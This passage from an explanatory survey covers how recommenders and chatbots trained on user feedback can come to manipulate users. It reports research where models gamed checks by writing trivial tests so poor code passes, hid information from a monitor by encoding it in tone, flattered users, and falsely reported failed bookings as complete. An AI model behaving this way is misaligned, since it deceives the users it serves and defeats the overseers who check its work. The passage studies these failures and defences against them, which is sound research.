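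If influence raises the best long-run average reward by ε per step, a long enough horizon favours it because this gain keeps accumulating. Reaching the right state and taking the influence action may lose some reward, but only a fixed amount. In a world with finitely many states and deterministic outcomes, any long sequence of steps consists of loops plus a short remainder, so a policy that leaves the person alone can beat its best long-run average by only a fixed total, however long it runs. If C is the sum of these two fixed amounts, then after H steps influence is ahead by at least εH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/ε.

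In the original hook example, a hooked user brings 0.8 clicks per step and a casual user 0.5, so hooking the user gains 0.3 clicks per step. There is a one-off loss of 0.5, because the first hook item brings 0.3 clicks instead of 0.8. Over a horizon of H steps, hooking therefore leads by 0.3H − 0.5 clicks, which is positive from H = 2. If the gain were 0.001 per step and the loss were 5, hooking would lead only at horizons of more than 5,000 steps. A "sufficiently long" horizon can thus be longer than any that engineers would use.

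The assumption about the averages is a long-run version of the premise that some change brings in more reward than is given up to produce it, so applying the theorem still requires measuring how changed people behave. If changed users eventually leave the service, the average reward from them falls to zero and the assumption fails. If people drift back to their old tastes, the change isn't permanent and the theorem doesn't apply, although influencing them might still increase the summed reward.

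### Drift without an incentive

A myopic recommender can also change people's preferences, even though its objective doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose a reader clicks on 42 per cent of political items and 40 per cent of sports items. Each item they see increases their interest in its topic, raising their click rate for that topic by 1 per cent of the remaining gap to 100 per cent. The recommender shows only politics because it gets more clicks today. After 100 items, the reader clicks on 79 per cent of political items and still on 40 per cent of sports items.

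The recommender would have made the same hundred choices for a reader whose interests never changed, so in Kasirzadeh and Evans's terms it does not exploit tampering. The reader's interests have still shifted a long way. The small initial lead for politics might have been a fluke in the data, but each choice makes the next one look better justified. The process is a *degenerate feedback loop* if it narrows the reader's interests to an extreme.

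Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news service with two loops of this kind. A small neural network predicts which type of article the current user will click and puts an article of that type at the top. It learns from each outcome in turn and is not rewarded for later clicks. Seeing the top article always makes that type of user more interested in its topic. The researchers based this rule on evidence that people find a false news story more credible if they have seen it before. Users also come back more often if the top article interested them, and less often if it didn't.

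Even with ordinary training, both the users' interests and the mix of users changed. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the service. Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learning system's inputs that the system itself causes. The shift is weak evidence about real news services because the researchers built it into the simulation, but it shows how a service can lose most of its variety even when it is trained only to improve its next prediction.

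Such shifts can be good. For example, a collision alarm that makes drivers brake changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. The researchers also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument, and the second might get in the way.

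### Incentives that a myopic learner can still pick up

So far we have assumed that an agent with γ = 0 ignores later reward. Krueger and colleagues show that this can be false, using four terms for the relation between a learner and an incentive:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve measured performance.
- It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and would go on doing so even with unlimited capacity and training.
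- It is *revealed* if the learner would, given enough capacity and training, learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually adopts the behaviour.

A service that could get more clicks over time by hooking its users has an incentive to do so. Myopic training, which optimises only immediate reward, is meant to hide this incentive from the learner but doesn't remove it, so a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure may reveal it. Even then, the learner may fail to pursue the incentive because the problem is too hard or there is too little data. Finding no manipulation in a weak system therefore doesn't show that the incentive is hidden.

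An *outer loop* can reveal an incentive. It is a second selection process around the main training, which compares models and keeps those that score best. Suppose ten myopic recommenders each serve a separate group of users for a month, and one happens to favour hook items. On the last day, its users click on 80 per cent of what they see, while users of the recommenders that show useful items click on 50 per cent. An outer loop that compares only that day's clicks will keep the recommender that hooked its users, even though none of the ten optimised anything beyond the next click. People can also act as an outer loop when they compare versions of a product and keep one.

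Krueger and colleagues studied *population-based training*, an automated outer loop that trains many learners side by side. Every few steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can select directly for behaviour.

### Two unit tests

The researchers designed two *unit tests* to find out which methods reveal a hidden incentive. The tasks are so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

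In the supervised-learning test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. It tries to minimise squared error, so the intended answer is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is no longer random on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but makes the next prediction easier. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade-off.

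The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up reward now to get more later, such as a recommender giving up clicks in order to get someone hooked.

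Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test and REINFORCE with γ = 0 passed the second. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, the learners often failed both, even though the loss, rewards and discount factor had not changed. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, and with shorter intervals between copying steps, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

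Learners failed even when each interval lasted one step, so a longer view of reward can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between a learner's current and recent actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is collecting the benefit when the outer loop measures its reward.

Separate experiments tested the two explanations. One isolated the longer view by using an outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards over each interval, and the agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. The other isolated the correlation by running Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, with the agent picking a random action 10 per cent of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

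Q-learning can go wrong here because it averages the rewards that followed each action. If both previous moves were equally common, the average would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat its last move mostly receives the rewards for defecting twice (−0.5) and cooperating twice (0), which make cooperation look better than it is. In the runs that failed, the estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal.

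A myopic recommender could make a similar mistake with hook items. Suppose it can't distinguish hooked users from casual ones, so it shows both the same thing. Hook items get more clicks on average than useful ones only when more than 40 per cent of users are hooked. Past that point, the recommender shows hook items to everybody and hooks the remaining casual users. It has a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, but its average for hook items includes clicks from users it has already changed.

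### Swapping learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*. They train several learners in separate copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to select the learner that made the sacrifice.

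In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tried population-based training in the simulated news service, with 20 learners and selection every ten steps. The recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, these shifts were larger than under ordinary training for recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and smaller for less accurate ones. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its users.

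Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation. It also assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, which would be hard to ensure on a social network, where users in different groups talk to each other.

### Long-term metrics and repeated retraining

Carroll and colleagues identify another way a system that looks myopic can behave as if it had a long horizon. A recommender might predict a long-run total for each item, such as how long the user will keep watching in this session, and pick the item with the highest prediction. It makes one choice at a time and does no planning, but each prediction is an estimate of an action value.

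Engineers then retrain the model on data from the latest version. Each retraining estimates the action values under the current policy, and each deployment improves the policy by choosing the items with the highest values. These are the two alternating steps of *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method that converges on the optimal policy if the estimates are accurate enough.

This can happen quickly, as in the original hook example, which has no clickbait. The service starts by showing useful items, apart from a few random trials of hook items. The model predicts each user's total future clicks, discounted at γ = 0.9.

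| Prediction | Useful item | Hook item |
|---|---|---|
| First training, casual user | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| First training, hooked user | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Second training, casual user | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Second training, hooked user | 7.7 | 8.0 |

After the first training, the service still shows useful items to casual users but shows hook items to the few people who became hooked in the trials. Those people click more, so the second training raises the predicted value of hooking someone. From then on the service hooks everyone, even though no engineer has enabled anything called "reinforcement learning".

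Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is roughly the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises. Engineers who want a myopic system therefore have to set γ to 0 and also check what its metric counts and how they choose between models. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate long-run predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real services also filter and reorder recommendations for variety. Nobody has measured how much these complications weaken the effect.

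### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Even a truly myopic system has the clickbait problem, and it does worse at tasks that need preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). The agent optimises one step at a time, but its reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much each action will help later.

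In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future reward. MONA replaces the second part:

choose a to maximise r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a judgement about the action's future usefulness. The overseer may be a person, a model of human judgements or another AI system. The approval must not depend on seeing what the action led to.

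In the service with all three items, an overseer who expects clickbait to make users trust the service less gives it an approval of −0.5 and gives the other two items 0. Useful items then score 0.5, hook items 0.3 and clickbait 0.2, so the agent shows useful items. The overseer has to recognise the clickbait, but doesn't need to know that hook items are habit-forming, because the agent gets no credit for a hooked user's later clicks.

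If the overseer instead set the approval by observing later clicks and summing them with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning again. An agent that went on to exploit the habit would receive an approval of 7.2 for the hook item.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, the researchers' term for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return. Using Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams, the researchers prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the approval it receives, but not any later state or reward. They also class Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks as a special case of MONA.

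### The code-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that solves programming problems in two steps. The model starts by writing ten tests that a correct program should pass. Another language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The first model then writes the program and earns reward according to how many of its own tests the program passes.

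This set-up allows a two-step hack in which the model writes tests that are correct but trivial, for example ones that all have the same right answer, and then writes a poor program that passes them. The model learned this strategy through ordinary reinforcement learning, because the reward for passing also reinforced the earlier choice of easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that were not used in training.

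MONA used the same ratings and rewards but trained the test-writing step only on the rating of the tests. The model had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds for each method. The MONA models also tried the hack during training but did not learn it. The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This instruction may have affected what it learned.

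In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, while the model trained with MONA did not.

The hack returned when the researchers based the approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval for the summary. The model being trained then learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy without the monitor detecting it. This is a reason not to base approval of a recommender's actions on what users later click.

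### What MONA gives up

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a good strategy unless the overseer can see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so overseers would probably not have approved it. MONA will generally earn less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the code-writing experiment shows that this is an advantage when the measure is faulty.

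How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's approval. The researchers prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future value of acting optimally, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future value of following that expert's policy.

Engineers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. In the researchers' grid-world experiment, longer horizons tended to improve performance but made reward hacking more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems that are much more capable than those of the day and whose strategies people can't reliably check. They did not recommend it for the systems of the day, whose risks they considered limited.

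MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as when a chatbot flatters someone to get a good rating for that one reply. The researchers name this as a case their method can't solve. How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. If a step were an entire evening's playlist, the agent could get a listener hooked and be rewarded for it within that step.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, shows how much the method depends on good approval. It returns to the grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original data, an ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never blocked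 the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of episodes.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version still showed no hacking, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most configurations were run only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due more to weak training than to safe approval.

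Heath suggests recommender systems as a future test, because they can raise engagement by gradually changing users' preferences. A short horizon suits that problem, but someone would still have to build an approval signal that tracks what is good for users rather than what keeps them engaged.

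## Deployed systems trained or selected for long-run engagement

Engineers at several large services have lengthened the training horizon rather than shortening it as MONA does. They have published the states, actions and rewards they use, along with results from live tests on millions of people. Their papers confirm two premises of Russell's argument for these services: the reward is based on users' behaviour, and training credits actions with later reward. The papers contain much less evidence on whether the systems learned to change users.

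### When to send a notification

A notification can bring someone back to an app, but too many can lead them to switch notifications off. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe how ByteDance handles this trade-off on Douyin, its Chinese short-video app, which has more than a billion users. The decision problem has these parts:

- *State*: information about the user, the current time, the time of the last notification and, optionally, the item on offer.
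- *Action*: whether to send a notification now, and how long to wait before deciding again.
- *Reward*: 1 when the user becomes active on the app, minus a penalty when the user withdraws permission to send notifications.
- *Horizon*: a period such as one day.

The team trained the system on more than six months of logs. One network learned which waiting times were associated with high and low returns, so that engineers can request a waiting time associated with a high return. Another uses the Bellman equation to estimate the values of sending and not sending a notification. If someone who usually opens the app hasn't done so by the evening, the system becomes more likely to send a notification, but it becomes less likely to send one to someone who rarely opens the app.

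ByteDance ran a 14-day test comparing a new system with Douyin's previous one, which planned each day's notifications in advance. With the new system, users were active on 0.28 per cent more days, and 1.9 per cent fewer people withdrew permission for notifications. If the average user were active on 20 days a month, the increase would be one extra active day a month for every 18 users.

With a one-day horizon, training gives a notification no credit for building a habit that brings the person back next week. The weight on the penalty for losing permission to send notifications varied between 0 and 1 during training, so the penalty never exceeded the reward for one visit, although the service may lose many later chances to reach that person. But the engineers compared whole systems by active days over two weeks, which would favour a system that built such habits within that time.

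### Early signs that people will keep coming back

Retention, meaning whether people keep using a service, is hard to train on directly because a return visit may come weeks after a recommendation and have many other causes. Engineers at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, looked for early behaviour that predicts retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting system, which now runs on Pinterest's home feed, search, related Pins and notifications.

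The team started with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded what each of them did on one particular day. About 4 per cent went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the team trained a model to predict who would. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were associated with a higher chance of becoming this active. So was skimming many topics, but once the team allowed for how many Pins each person had seen, skimming was associated with a lower chance.

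These are correlations. Someone planning a wedding may save many pictures and return often, whatever Pinterest recommends. Wang and colleagues also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, and they acknowledge that this evidence is observational.

The engineers then turned the signs into rewards. The main one adds up what the user does in the rest of the session after a recommendation:

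r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a weighted count of actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots. A supervised model predicts this total for each Pin, and the ranking system adds the prediction to its score. The model makes one prediction at a time, without a reinforcement learning algorithm, yet the system favours Pins that lead to more reward later. This is the kind of long-term metric that Carroll and colleagues warned can lengthen a system's effective horizon.

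The engineers use a separate automated search to set how much each prediction counts in the ranking, choosing weights that improve retention without lowering immediate engagement. This makes the search an outer loop, like the ones Krueger and colleagues simulated, and its horizon extends beyond the session the model predicts.

In live tests lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1 per cent. In an earlier test, reported in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest trained a model on whether people went back to Pins they had saved. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

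As a reason for looking further ahead, Wang and colleagues cite work arguing that optimising for short-term signals can make recommendations more alike and discourage people from returning. They also added a penalty, similar to one on clickbait, for Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The first version counted any visit of under a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were engaging and returning less. The engineers, who would have kept the first version without the longer measurement, halved the limit for those users and relaunched. The trends were then positive for both frequent and less frequent users.

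### Turning viewers into followers

Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video company, has a more explicit aim. Its engineers set out to "progressively strengthen the mutual stickiness" between viewers and the authors they watch (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*). They expect viewers to progress from clicking on an author's videos to following the author and then sending paid virtual gifts.

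The state describes the viewer, the author and their history together, including total watch time and gifts. The action is a number that raises or lowers the author's item in the ranking. The reward is 1 for each click, substantial view, follow or gift, and the system estimates a separate value for each kind of response. It discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9, which worked best in simulation.

Here a step runs from one interaction between a viewer and an author to their next, however long that takes. A gift ten interactions later therefore has the same weight whether those interactions take an evening or several months. Learning is difficult because the next state may not arrive for weeks and the company can't store every pair's full history. Its logs contained a usable sequence only 47 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the next state, which lets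 the system assign value to a relationship from the first interaction.

They tested the system on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, another app from the company, from July to October 2024. More than 20 million users received it. These are the changes relative to the ordinary ranking:

| Outcome | Change | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +38.6% | 13.4% to 60.3% |
| People sending gifts each week | +5.4% | 0.1% to 8.7% |
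| New followers gained by authors | +8.3% | 0.9% to 14.4% |

If all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32 per cent more, though the wide intervals make this figure very uncertain. Li and colleagues do not report asking viewers whether they were glad they spent the money.

A later test on Kuaishou's video feed used the value of watch time instead, and the effects were far smaller. Watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. The retention gain is only 210 people per million, though Li and colleagues write that a gain of this size reflects millions of additional active users.

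Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* that Kuaishou fully launched a recommender that used reinforcement learning to increase retention, and that retention and daily use rose. Kuaishou's more recent OneRec recommender, described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), also has a reinforcement learning stage, which raised time in the app by 0.26 per cent. But Matveev and colleagues point out that this stage aligns the recommender with a model that scores items, rather than optimising long-term reward.

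### Earlier systems at Facebook, YouTube and Meta

Companies have tested this approach on users since at least 2018, when Facebook's engineers described their notification system in *Horizon*. Ie, Jain and colleagues at Google followed with a test on YouTube's home page, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019). Xu, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta, Facebook's parent company, later applied reinforcement learning to an auction-based recommender of the kind used for adverts, as described in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

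| | Facebook notifications | YouTube home page | Meta's auction system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Features of the person and the notification | The user's history, past responses and fixed traits | Past interactions, demographics and interests elsewhere on the platform |
| Action | Send or drop | A list of videos | One item to show |
| Reward | Interactions and activity, minus a penalty for each notification sent | Engagement with the videos | 1 for a "conversion", such as a purchase or subscription |
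| Horizon | Discounted future reward | Discounted by elapsed time, up to a fixed number of days | About 15 days, with γ ≈ 0.8 per day |
| Live test | "Significant" gains, with no figures | More engagement per session over three weeks | 4 to 10 per cent more conversions over six weeks |

Facebook's engineers had previously sent notifications based on predicted clicks. They wanted to measure what a notification *adds*, including effects that appear much later. Someone about to open the app anyway may be very likely to click, but sending the notification is then hardly more valuable than dropping it, so the new system might not send it. The engineers also kept the share of notifications sent close to its old level, so the gains did not come just from sending more.

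Ie and colleagues wanted YouTube to be able to give up some engagement now for more later, for example by probing a user's interests or improving satisfaction. They measured delay by elapsed time because visits to the home page can be minutes or weeks apart. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another YouTube recommender that only nominated candidate videos, while a separate model built the page from these and other videos.

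*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) considers an even longer period, valuing an item by all the reward expected over the user's remaining time on the service. It interprets discounting as the chance that the user leaves. If recommendations also affect whether people stay, the recommender has an incentive to keep them.

Xu and colleagues come closest to stating Russell's argument as a design goal. They write that a good policy gains conversions partly by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". In their model, though, a state includes the record of what the user has seen and done, so someone who has just read a clear introduction to a product may be more likely to convert without any change in taste.

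The Meta and YouTube methods also differ in how easily they could arrive at a strategy like hooking. Xu and colleagues estimated each item's value by assuming that the old system would make all later choices, then added these estimates to the auction's scores, where they made up less than 8 per cent of the total. In the useful-item and hook-item example, one round of this kind of training does not lead the system to hook casual users, but a second round does. Ie and colleagues describe repeated training and deployment on YouTube as a form of policy iteration, which could supply that second round.

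### Better service or changed users

A system can increase long-run use by matching people's existing tastes more closely, contacting them at better moments, or changing what they want. Any of these can produce the same rise in active days. None of the studies by Zhang, Wang, Li, Xu and their colleagues reports asking users about their preferences before and after the test.

The nearest measurement comes from Pinterest. One of its rewards gives extra weight when a person engages with a Pin unlike any of their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content, which Pinterest calls "use cases", rose by 0.18 per cent. People may have developed new interests, or the feed may have uncovered interests they already had. Clicks can't show which happened, just as they couldn't show whether an article had made Bob interested in politics.

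The Kwai test offers better evidence of influence, because a follow is a lasting change that affects what someone sees later. The system was rewarded for follows and the gifts that came after them, and its users followed more authors. If this result holds up, a deployed system trained on later reward did change part of the user's state. But the reward counted each follow directly, so the system didn't have to discover that followers are more valuable. Following a singer one already loves is also a much smaller change than a shift in political opinions.

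Evidence that a system gives up clicks now for more use later would also support Russell's argument, though it wouldn't settle it. In Li and colleagues' offline simulation, simulated users clicked on 59 per cent of items under the ordinary ranking and 50 per cent under the new system, but their sessions were more than six times as long under the new system. The new system also recommended a much wider variety of authors, so the simulated users may have stayed longer because of the variety, without any change in their tastes.

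Effects that grow during a test are also ambiguous. Facebook's new notification system at first performed about as well as the old one and then did better, which its engineers attribute to daily retraining on its own data. On Douyin, a version trained on the returns in old logs gained early but lost almost all of that gain, while the version that used the Bellman equation kept improving. Zhang and colleagues think the first version lost its gain because the old logs contained too many poor decisions. Gradual changes in users could also produce these trends.

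The method Google used to study adverts could show whether the Douyin system had a lasting effect on users. If people from the Douyin test still opened the app more often once everyone received the same notifications, the system must have had such an effect. Zhang, Wang, Li, Xu and their colleagues report no such comparison. Even a lasting effect wouldn't show that the system had *exploited* its influence in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense.

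### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers also choose between models by watching how people respond. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a short account of what happened a few days later and a longer one on 2 May.

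OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make the problem worse.

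This is OpenAI's early assessment. The company does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

Before the launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Despite their comments, it launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

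By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company said it would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

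A thumbs-up rewards a single reply, so flattery can earn it immediately, much as clickbait earns a click. The GPT-4o episode shows that training and selecting a model on users' approval can produce one that its developer considers harmful, but not that the model learned to change people to gain approval later. Neither account measures how the update affected users' beliefs or habits, although both mention possible harms such as distress or emotional over-reliance.

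### Choosing models by return visits

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". These measures can have very different horizons. In a side-by-side test, a person chooses which of two replies they prefer now. If usage patterns include how often people come back, the comparison covers as many days or weeks as the test lasts.

Suppose a developer trains several models, each on ratings of single replies, and gives each one to a separate group of users for T days. The developer then keeps the model i with the highest value of

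V_i = E[visits on day 1 + visits on day 2 + … + visits on day T, given model i].

This is an undiscounted return over T days. It isn't calculated during training, but the choice between models depends on it. If a reply on the first day helps create a habit that brings the user back three weeks later, that visit can affect which model is chosen.

In an invented example, replies from a plain model and a flattering one receive a thumbs-up equally often, so a reward based on those ratings favours neither. Users of the plain model return on half of all days. Users of the flattering model do the same at first, but then become attached to it:

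| Share of days on which users return | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 14.0 |
| Flattering model | 50% | 52% | 55% | 58% | 15.1 |

A one-week test finds no difference, while a four-week test selects the flattering model.

Selection of this kind is a much weaker search than training. It can only pick from models developers have made, and picking one of eight gives at most three bits of information. Small differences in return rates are also hard to detect. But developers can repeat the selection many times. OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments separately before combining them into an update, and it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If adjustments selected for higher return rates carry over into later versions, their effects can build up.

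A longer test, like a longer training horizon, can expose harm that eventually drives people away, such as flattery that leads to poor advice. Pinterest's engineers caught their mistake with less frequent users this way.

Whether OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction helps therefore depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Ratings collected later might still favour flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that people put more trust in chatbots that endorsed them. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less. A measure based on return visits might count these people as successes, whereas asking them how much they enjoyed the chatbot would show a decline.

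## Language models trained on users' reactions

The thumbs-up reward that OpenAI added to GPT-4o scored one reply at a time. Developers can also train a chatbot on whole conversations, so that an early reply gets credit for how the user reacts several messages later. Only the second method directly rewards a chatbot for changing users in ways that raise their later ratings.

### A conversation as a decision problem

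In a chat, the state is the dialogue so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the action is the model's next reply. The next state adds that reply and the user's response to it. The reward is a rating, such as a thumbs-up, which may come straight away or later in the conversation. The user's mood, beliefs and trust stay hidden, as they do in a record of clicks.

*Single-turn* training takes dialogues from a fixed collection and scores one reply to each, so it is a contextual bandit problem. A comforting reply may get a thumbs-up by improving the user's mood, but if it also makes them rely on the chatbot the following week, that reliance does not increase the reply's reward.

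*Multi-turn* training is full reinforcement learning. The model gives several replies in a conversation, a real or simulated user answers each one, and training maximises the expected sum of the ratings.

*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The chatbot talks to a *user simulator*, a second language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. The chatbot has a group of complete conversations for each task, and training makes its replies more likely if they come from a conversation whose reward was above the group's average. The reward is for the task, so influencing the simulated user increases the reward only where it helps complete the task.

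### Gaming a rating or changing a person

A chatbot can get better ratings in two ways without giving better answers. It can please users without changing them, for example by telling them what they want to hear, or it can change what they believe, want or do so that they give higher ratings later.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call the behaviour they studied *feedback gaming*. They reserve "tampering" for deeper, longer-lasting manipulation, such as changing someone's preferences or values. Such tampering by a chatbot is the counterpart of user tampering by a recommender.

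The distinction between gaming a user's feedback and changing the user is less clear when the change is to the user's beliefs. A chatbot that falsely reports a booking as complete gets a thumbs-up because the user believes it. Williams and colleagues still class this as gaming, because the chatbot exploits a flaw in how the user rates responses without changing the user's standards.

### Repeated training on simulated thumbs-up

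Williams and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot would learn if its developer kept retraining it on users' reactions. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. For the users, they generated 128,000 opening prompts covering four kinds of conversation. Each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot holds a batch of conversations with simulated users.
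2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counts as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely.

The next round starts from the updated chatbot. When a conversation has two replies, their average rating determines which group it goes into, and both replies get that group's label. The first reply therefore gets credit for the user's reaction to the second.

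| Conversation | Opening prompts | Replies | What the chatbot learned | How this raised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful habits | Approving a wish the user already had |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with any view, however extreme | Approving a view the user already held |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | 2 | To hide failed bookings or discourage the user from booking | Giving a false belief, or changing the user's plans |
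| Action advice | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the risks of a harmful action | Changing what the user does |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some action-advice ones. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicines from work to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and encouraged her to hide it. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

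The therapy and political conversations are cases of gaming. The chatbot replies only once in each, so it gains nothing by strengthening a user's wish or opinion. Real people might still change as a side effect. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raises trust, and they argue that it also drives engagement and so leaves developers with little incentive to curb it.

### Advice that changes what the user does

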